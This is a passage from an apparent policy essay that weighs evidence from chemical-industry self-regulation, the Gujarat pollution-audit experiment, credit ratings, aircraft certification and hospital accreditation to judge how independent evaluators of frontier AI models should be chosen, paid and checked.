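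A British parliamentary committee similarly wanted ministers to follow a formal procedure, including a report to Parliament, whenever they changed an agency's framework document, but the government refused. Other British reformers wanted to copy New Zealand, where ministers choose what an agency must produce and answer for the results, while its chief executive answers for producing it. For an AI test, the rule-writers would set the number of attempts at 100 and answer for whether that was enough, while the tester would answer for running them properly.

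Testers would still have to make some choices, because no rule can anticipate everything a new model will do. They could publish these choices with the results, including the instructions they gave the model, how they counted refusals and which runs they discarded. If someone disputed a choice, the rule-writers would settle the dispute, and their decision would apply to every developer. Without publication, most complaints would come from developers, because a developer such as Halden will object if a tester makes too many attempts but has no reason to object to too few. The rule-writers would also have to review some passing results that no developer had disputed, or let outside researchers ask for a review.

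Sending disputes back to the rule-writers takes time. If they needed ten days to settle each one, three disputes in a row would use up even the thirty days that Hassabis's proposal allows at most for testing. A deadline after which the tester's choice stood would save time but give the power to decide back to the tester. A rule that kept the model off the market until the dispute was settled would let even a weak objection harm the developer by delaying the release.

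Separating policy from implementation also requires experts on both sides. Rule-writers cannot set a sensible number of attempts, or judge a complaint about elicitation, unless they know how to test a model themselves. Nguyen and colleagues expect such people to be an oversight body's scarcest resource, and two organisations would compete for them. The rule-writers could borrow staff from developers, but that would bring the industry back into the work that separation was supposed to protect. Christopher Carrigan's study of the US offshore oil regulator raises a related concern, that closely connected tasks become harder to coordinate when different organisations perform them.

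A detailed rule can also go out of date. If someone finds a better way to draw out models' abilities, a test that uses the old instructions and tools will underestimate how dangerous a model is. The rule-writers could require the "best available" method, which would keep the test current but let the tester decide what is best. Or they could name the new method and revise the rule every few months. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of its score on one test at one time. That would suit models that keep changing, but it is harder to specify in advance what makes a process sound than to specify a number of attempts, so evaluators would have to make more of the policy themselves.

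## Whether industry programmes weaken over time

Supporters of separation assume that a body's standards tend to slip over the years, and they want to prevent this. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers a way to check that assumption. US chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, and several research teams have used those reports, along with accident records, to compare the programme's members with non-members.

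### Codes without outside checks

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. According to Jennifer Nash, American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public thinks lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

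In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The American programme's six codes contained more than 100 practices, on subjects from emergency planning to the transport of chemicals. The codes specified procedures but not results. For example, the pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste and releases but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year in a report signed by its chief executive.

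No outsider had to check these reports. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

### Members' emissions

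King and Lenox gathered emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Responsible Care grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Most members were large, so together they owned about a third of the plants. The reported chemicals ranged from food colouring to phosgene, a chemical weapon, so King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type, and scored each firm by how far its plants were above or below the prediction.

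From 1990 to 1996, Responsible Care members' scores improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members' did. This difference is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, but unlikely to be due to chance. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm, but that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during those years, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

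The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before Responsible Care, while members' was only about 2 points higher. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

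Members may have differed from non-members in ways that King and Lenox could not measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried to correct for this by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If local pressure forces a company such as Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the whole company less, but the pressure does not directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. They could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of joining from the effect of those unmeasured differences.

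This early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' toxic air pollution per employee was about 20 per cent higher than non-members'. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Emissions across the sample fell by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would offset between three and four years of the decline.

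The size of the estimate depends on the sample and method, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. The early version also looked for reductions at a minority of plants, and found statistically significant ones at only about 1 per cent of members' plants.

### Whether the programme attracted polluters

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three threats to industry programmes: adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Adverse selection occurs when badly run firms join to improve their image. Moral hazard occurs when members stop trying because outsiders can no longer tell them apart from better firms. Free riding occurs when firms benefit from the industry's improved reputation but leave the work to others.

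A polluter has good reason to join a programme that never expels anyone. After an accident or in a lawsuit, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. It can also learn cheap ways to reduce emissions that better-run companies already use, so the firms that most need help may join because they want to improve.

In 1990 members of Responsible Care emitted more than similar non-members and also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. The association had imposed the programme on companies that were already members, so this alone does not show that the programme attracted polluters. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and King and Lenox found that they too were dirtier than firms that stayed out. Companies that left were also relatively dirty, so there was no sign of clean companies leaving to avoid association with polluters.

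Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Researchers cannot tell from a programme that has never expelled anyone whether the threat of expulsion would have kept polluters away or made them improve.

### Members' accidents

Responsible Care's record on accidents looks better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* examined 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. It counted 304 accidents that had killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members.

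Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated how many accidents members would have had if they had not joined. They used a federal rule that required companies to control certain hazardous air pollutants whether or not they belonged to the programme. Companies with a high share of these pollutants had to pay for controls anyway, so joining cost them less. The equipment they installed cleans air before it leaves the plant and should have little effect on falls or explosions inside.

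On this basis they estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year with Responsible Care and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

The larger figure, 69 per cent, is doubtful for other reasons too. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also made separate estimates for accidents that involved breaches of the codes or chemical hazards such as leaks and fires. They estimated that without the programme there would have been 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. This is impossible, because the total includes these accidents, and it shows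 how imprecise the estimates are. The programme may well have prevented some accidents, but the 69 per cent estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

### Why the results for pollution and accidents differ

One explanation is that a disaster like Bhopal harms every member by damaging the whole industry's reputation, while routine emissions rarely make the news. Nuclear operators are similarly exposed to each other's accidents.

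The evidence does not fit this explanation well. Most of the accidents in the study were nothing like Bhopal, and a worker's death after a fall hardly affects a competitor's reputation. If members had been policing one another to protect the industry's name, they would presumably have worked hardest to prevent deaths. The study found no clear effect on deaths, but it covered only about 100 fatal accidents, so it could have missed a modest effect.

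Emissions also damaged the industry's shared reputation. King and Lenox note that public concern about the industry's environmental record had historically focused on toxic releases during manufacturing. But they observe that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without changing what its members do. A polluting company suffers only if people notice and object, unlike a fishing community, which loses its fish if it overfishes, no matter what anyone thinks.

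Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead explain the difference by what each company gains and spends. A company that prevents an accident saves on its own insurance and legal liability, and it can often do so through closer attention from managers. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and the company may get nothing back, particularly for substances that the law does not restrict.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies needed a programme to do something that already paid because senior managers overlook safety when nothing draws their attention to it. Responsible Care made chief executives sign reports, and executives from leading firms pressed lagging firms at quarterly regional meetings. Workers also have a reason to follow safety instructions because they want to avoid injury.

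Their explanation fits the evidence better than shared harm does, but they did not test it directly. A direct test would compare each accident's cost to the company responsible with its cost to the rest of the industry, to see which better predicted members' improvement.

The two explanations imply different things for an AI safety body. If shared harm makes members behave, they will take the most care to prevent disasters that could bring restrictions on all of them. If private savings matter more, the body will do best on problems that already cost developers money, such as model theft, and worst on harm to outsiders that nobody can trace to a particular company.

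### What outside certification added

Responsible Care twice changed how it checked members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) recount in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that in 1996 the association began a review in which people from other chemical companies visited members' headquarters and plants, but did not audit the company or identify breaches of regulations. In June 2002 the association approved certification by independent third parties, which became compulsory in 2005. Members had to renew their certificates every three years.

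In 2002, when reporters asked about critical research, the industry pointed out that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and that a new mandatory security programme required third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle. King later wrote that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he says effective programmes need impartial evaluation and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

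The new certificates should therefore have helped, but there is little sign that they did. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other plants in the industry. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues had cited a 2013 draft of the same study as evidence that certification reduced emissions, but that result is not in the published version.

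Li and colleagues used the same approach for accidents at 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. Members' facilities averaged 3.2 serious accidents a year in the ten years before certification became compulsory and 3.8 in the six years after. Non-members' facilities averaged 5.9 before and 6.0 after. After adjusting for government inspections and other differences, Li and colleagues found no significant effect from compulsory certification. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic), reached the same conclusion with a sample of 1,136 facilities.

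Serious accidents are so rare that even a useful reform could have no detectable effect. The margin of error in the 2014 version ranges from about 0.4 fewer to 0.6 more accidents a year per 100 plants. Members had only about 0.8 a year per 100 plants, so certification could have halved their accidents without a detectable effect in the study.

Certification may also have checked the wrong thing. Certifiers examined a company's management system, meaning its procedures for planning, acting and reviewing results. A company could have excellent procedures for meeting an undemanding target it had set itself. Li and colleagues report that studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also relies on independent certifiers, have found improvements at certified plants. But those plants chose to seek certification, whereas Responsible Care required it of every member,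 willing or not.

### Weak effects and drift

Most of this evidence compares members with non-members. That comparison can show that a programme had little effect, but it can't by itself show that the programme got worse. None of these studies set out to track the body's rules, penalties and governors over time, though they do contain some information about Responsible Care at different dates.

| Feature | Earlier | Later |
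|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Six codes of practice | New management system in 2003; revised or new codes in 2008, 2009 and 2012 |
| Checks on members | Self-assessment only | Peer review from 1996; compulsory outside certification from 2005 |
| Expulsions for breaking the codes | None by 2000 | Still none in Li and colleagues' 2014 account |
| Type of member | Dirtier than non-members in 1990 | Firms that joined in 1991–96 were also dirtier |
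| Effect on emissions | No reduction found for 1988–2001 | No discernible effect of certification by 2010 |
| Effect on accidents | Reduction found for 1988–2001 | No significant reduction found for 1995–2010 |

Responsible Care's written rules and checks became stricter, which is the opposite of drift. Enforcement could not become much weaker, because the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the programme's effect on pollution separately for different periods and found no significant reduction in any of them, so there is no sign of an early benefit that was later lost. They also cite Givel, who studied previously confidential association documents and argues that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If he is right, it was weak from the start because its founders wanted little more from it.

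Only the results on accidents look like drift. Li and colleagues applied a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the later period and found that members no longer had a significant advantage. They suggest that the programme may have helped only firms that joined early, and only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry may have caught up.

Suppose members have one accident per 100 plants every year, while non-members start with two and gradually improve to one. Members lose their advantage although their safety has not changed, and the programme may deserve some credit if non-members copied its methods. If the programme had drifted, members' rate would instead rise from one to two while non-members' rate stayed at two. The gap between the groups disappears in both cases, so measuring only the gap would not distinguish them.

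The two accident studies may also disagree for technical reasons. In the earlier data, a company's share of hazardous air pollutants helped predict whether it would join. In the later data it did not, so the correction for differences between members and non-members no longer worked well. The later sample also had 150 accidents, about half as many as the earlier one, which made any remaining benefit harder to detect.

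A programme can also fall behind while its rules stay the same. Li and colleagues report that by 2002 the association recognised that US regulation had caught up with Responsible Care's requirements. The programme was losing outside support, and companies were starting to distance themselves from it. The association responded by adding certification. This fits the view that industry bodies tighten their rules under pressure, though certification appears to have changed paperwork more than results.

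Campaigners ran a simpler test in 1992 and again in 1998. In the first, the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 facilities belonging to members and asked nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. In 1998, 25 per cent of facilities were willing and able to share the required information. Members performed badly both times. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they give no sign of decline.

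There is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care was weak than that it got weaker. It is also only one programme, and it began with so few outside checks that it is a poor guide to whether a body with real inspectors and penalties would keep using them. To find that out, researchers would need a yearly record of how many violations a body found, what it did about them and who sat on its board. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, even a clear decline in that record would not prove capture unless the members had acted to cause it.

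Such a record is hard to assemble without the body's help. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few industries have to report as much as American chemical companies do. Outsiders could check an AI safety body for drift only if it published comparable test results from its first year onward, along with any changes to the tests.

Even in the chemical industry, access to information seems to have worsened. The association gave King and Lenox its membership records in the 1990s, but later refused to give them to Li and colleagues, despite repeated calls and emails. The researchers had no membership data for 2002 to 2004, the years just before certification became compulsory, and had to assume that any firm on the lists in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member throughout.

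## Conflicts of interest when private parties carry out public functions

Outside certification did little to improve Responsible Care. This may be because certifiers had nothing to gain from upsetting their customers, the chemical companies, though none of the studies tested this explanation. Separating rule-writers from testers would not solve this problem, because testers who cannot change a rule can still misreport whether a firm has broken it. How often they do so may depend on who chooses, pays and employs them.

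### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The auditors measured pollution but had no power over the limits, which came from the law, or over penalties, which the Gujarat Pollution Control Board imposed. However, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

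As safeguards, the rules required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Even so, the board, the plants and the auditors all thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so auditors were presumably making up some of their readings.

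Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
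- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The colleges also repeated some of the auditors' readings under the old system, without warning them. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

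The new system cut these false reports by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. That estimate is less certain, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings nearly halves it. The fall in air pollution, taken on its own, could have been due to chance.

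The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because of how the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. The dirtiest plants were therefore the most likely to be punished after an honest report, and they made almost all the cuts in pollution. Honest auditing helped because a public authority was prepared to act on the worst results.

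Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of payment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had no randomly chosen comparison group without the bonus. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no repeat visits can keep the extra money, or share it with the plant, and still invent the readings. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even with repeat visits.

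Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait for the court's permission. In 2015 it began to assign auditors at random and fix their fees. By 2019 it had not introduced independent repeat visits, and its own officials were checking the audit reports. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

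An official who only reads a report may not notice that an auditor has invented a plausible number. Without repeat readings, the board would also struggle to tell whether auditors were returning to their old habits. The experiment lasted only two years, which is too short to settle whether they would. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might weaken if the people who repeat the readings began to collude with auditors.

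### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until July 1974, Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its corporate bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P switched to charging issuers, after which S&P's rose to match them. A general change in the bond market cannot easily explain the rise, because it would have affected both agencies' ratings. The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, but it saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The published version (Jiang et al., 2012)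 adds that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, which suggests that the conflict of interest was responsible.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation. Companies that hire an agency may give it private information, which would improve its ratings. The study found that, after the change, the default predictions of agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely than those of agencies paid by investors. S&P could have raised some ratings because it learned that the borrowers were safer than it had thought.

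Both explanations may be partly right. The second points to an advantage of letting developers hire their own evaluators, since a developer may show more to an evaluator it has chosen than to a stranger. But investors can eventually check a rating agency's record against defaults on thousands of bonds, while an AI evaluator may underestimate the risk of a rare disaster for years without anyone noticing.

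Nguyen and colleagues consider issuer-paid credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and note that this model undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that, when two teams at a single agency assessed complex debt securities, the internal surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Separate staff may therefore preserve an honest opinion inside an organisation with a conflict of interest, but this helps the public only if that opinion determines the rating.

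### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Rating agencies are at least separate companies from the issuers, but in American aviation some of the people who check a manufacturer's designs are its own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the requirements, and Boeing staff known as authorized representatives check on the FAA's behalf that aircraft comply.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, led Congress to investigate the FAA's delegation of authority. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* examines conflicts of interest in its chapter on this delegation. AirInsight quotes its finding that authorized representatives several times failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler adds that a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass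 them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately. At the time, Boeing was competing with Airbus and trying to cut costs and keep the aircraft on schedule.

The FAA also sometimes gave in to Boeing. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee thought this was consistent with a recent survey in which FAA staff described managers who put the industry's aims first. So even if government engineers had replaced Boeing's representatives and given better warnings, managers might still have ignored them.

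*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) states that the committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it represents one party's account. One aircraft also cannot show whether delegated checks fail more often than the FAA's own. But in the 2016 case, the representative noticed a problem and raised it with the employer instead of the regulator, which shows how a checker's employer can matter without any bribe or false reading.

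Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but required the FAA to approve individual representatives and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. This limits the pressure on Boeing's representatives but does not remove its source, because Boeing still pays and promotes them.

### Hospitals and their accreditors

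Hospital inspection provides some evidence against the idea that private inspectors do worse than public ones because their clients pay them. Crist explains that to receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, a hospital must either pass a state inspection or be accredited by an approved private organisation. Hospitals that want accreditation choose an accreditor and pay its fees. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission.

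*Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) describes a study by Lam and colleagues, who compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had inspected, using records of more than 4 million patients aged 65 or over. They found no association between accreditation and lower mortality. Accredited hospitals had only slightly fewer readmissions within 30 days for 15 common conditions, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations.

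Accredited hospitals did not do worse than the others, as they might have if payment by hospitals had made accreditors dangerously lax, but their wealth may have hidden some of the harm. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told the press that large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people had expected them to have better outcomes (Advisory Board, 2018). The study also measured patient outcomes, which depend on much besides inspection. It did not check accreditors' findings against repeat inspections, the way the researchers in Gujarat checked pollution readings.

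Pellegrini (2019) objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. He cited a count of other studies in which 13 per cent were neutral, 5 per cent had mixed results and 2 per cent were negative, so about 80 per cent must have been favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of research from many countries, is also broadly favourable to accreditation. Of the studies it covers on patients' outcomes, 15 found benefits, 5 found no benefit and none found overall harm.

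Much of this research, however, provides little evidence on whether a state inspector would have been better than a private accreditor. Some of the studies compare hospitals that closely meet an accreditor's standards with hospitals that do not. The accreditor's own staff also wrote some of the research. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) was written by a team made up mostly of Joint Commission employees.

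Competition between accreditors could still lower standards if hospitals preferred the more lenient one. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV, on 24 outcomes. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and with 24 comparisons one difference could easily arise by chance. These results give no sign that either accreditor was more lenient, although both could have been equally lenient.

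### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

Supporters of licensed AI verifiers often cite aviation and financial auditing as models of independence. A 2026 Fortune opinion piece supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly, and that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. Both statements are true, but Boeing's employees did some of the checking on the 737 MAX, and companies generally choose and pay their auditors.

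*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the verifier model, says the builder, tester and standard-setter would be three separate entities. Gujarat's plants, auditors and regulator were also separate, yet the auditors routinely misreported. LawAI points out that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Gujarat's plants also chose and paid their auditors before the experiment.

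The experiment's four changes could work for AI, but each would need some adjustment.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for an AI test | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | A public agency picks the evaluator | Few organisations can test a frontier model |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | A levy on developers pays for every test | The fee must cover enough computing and staff time |
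| Repeat readings | A second evaluator reruns the test | The developer must keep the same version of the model available |
| Bonus for accuracy | Evaluators earn more when others can reproduce their results | Two evaluators may overlook the same danger |

Repeat tests would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20 per cent chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one is repeated is 89 per cent. An evaluator who falsifies a single result for Halden 5 would face only a 20 per cent chance of a repeat. With so few frontier models, a second evaluator could check every release instead of a sample.

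Random choice would be harder, since Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year of the experiment. It could also waste knowledge, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year where learning about a client is costly. A public agency could, for example, assign an evaluator to Halden for three years and then replace it, without giving Halden a say.

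Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers depends on them for access to their models. Nguyen and colleagues report that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator that criticises Halden 5 too harshly may not get to test Halden 6. For a non-profit whose donors expect it to test leading models, losing access could be almost as damaging as losing a fee. A central pool of money would not remove this dependence, so the law or a long-term contract would have to guarantee access as well.

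In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit could be closed and lose its water and electricity, yet about 30 per cent of plants did not submit one in a typical year. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding audits. If AI developers can decline a test, those with the most dangerous models may be the most likely to do so, and the published results would then make the industry look safer than it is.

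The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, told an interviewer that nobody was forcing AI companies to work with outside experts. Illinois has since passed its audit requirement, but it does not apply until 2028. Brundage founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote audits. Its funding also shows how hard it is to find money with no connection to the industry. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that its donors include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives. A critic could still ask about donations from employees who want more scrutiny, even though they differ from a fee paid by the company under review.

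Evaluators who might later work for a company they evaluate have a conflict of interest, even if they are paid centrally and chosen at random. Suppose an evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of moving to Halden for an extra $500,000 a year, and believes that a harsh report would reduce the chance to 10 per cent. Writing that report would lower the evaluator's expected pay by $100,000 for each year the new job would last. Problems can also arise after someone leaves, as when former staff of the US accounting inspectorate helped an audit firm obtain the inspectorate's confidential inspection plans.

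None of the studies of audits, ratings or hospitals measured how job prospects affect a checker's findings. A waiting period before an evaluator may join a developer would reduce the temptation to favor a possible future employer, but a long one could discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues propose a career path and conflict rules for evaluators, and suggest scholarships in return for public service to bring more people into the work.

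### Insurance instead of verifiers

LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which would give the insurers assessing their risk a financial stake in being right. Unlike a verifier, which collects its fee even if it wrongly clears a model, an insurer that makes the same mistake may have to pay for the damage out of its own capital.

Suppose Halden must carry $2 billion of cover, and releasing Halden 5 without extra safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. If a disaster would use up the whole policy, the insurer's expected claims rise from $10 million to $30 million a year. The insurer would want to charge Halden about $20 million more a year, or insist on the safeguards. Halden would have a reason to add them if they cost less than the increase in its premium.

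An insurer may invest more in safety than its customers would. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) illustrates this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for protecting them, while an insurer that covers most of the street gains from fewer claims across all the houses it covers. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could benefit from paying for a test that all of them could use.

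Insurers would still have a conflict of interest, because the developer would probably choose its insurer and pay the premiums. An insurer that underestimates the danger can offer the lowest price and win Halden's business. If the chance of disaster is 1.5 per cent a year, the insurer has an 86 per cent chance of going ten years without one. By then, the managers who underpriced the policy may have collected their bonuses and left. The insurer's shareholders would eventually bear the loss, which a verifier's clients can't usually expect of the verifier, but the warning could come too late to protect the public.

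The limit on cover also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent a disaster. If a disaster would cause $100 billion of harm, the extra risk from Halden 5 costs society $1 billion a year on average. The insurer would pay only 2 per cent of that, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than $20 million a year on reducing the risk. A higher limit would improve its incentives, although few insurers might be willing to offer one. An insurer also has little reason to worry about harm that no court would make the developer pay for.

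Insurers would also need access to the models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers claim to have exist. That problem mainly concerns businesses that use AI, and a developer's insurer could require inspections as a condition of cover. But cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS says that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers make customers control their risks instead of only pricing those risks.

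If commercial insurers refused to cover frontier models, developers could insure one another, as American nuclear operators in effect did. Each would then have money at stake in the others' safety and a reason to pay for good inspectors. But this would recreate an industry-run body and give it an additional power over its members' competitors. If the law required insurance, the established developers could keep a start-up off the market by refusing to cover it.

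## What happened when regulators and industry bodies were split

Established firms have used a private regulator against competitors before. In the early 1990s, committees of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's main predecessor, decided which brokerage firms could join it. In a 1996 report, the SEC found that a New York committee made up mostly of established dealers had pressed for close scrutiny of firms whose trading methods those dealers disliked, sometimes delaying their applications substantially. The NASD moved its regulatory work to a separate company that year. Reformers have also split the oversight of American accounting, offshore oil and British advertising. They separated different things in each case, and usually added new funding or legal powers at the same time.

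### Stockbrokers and the Nasdaq market

The NASD both owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers called market makers quoted a price to buy each stock and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference, called the spread. Prices mostly moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that odd eighths, such as $20⅛, were virtually absent from the quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. If every quote is a multiple of a quarter, the dealers' lowest selling price must be at least 25 cents above their highest buying price. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at those prices would lose at least $250.

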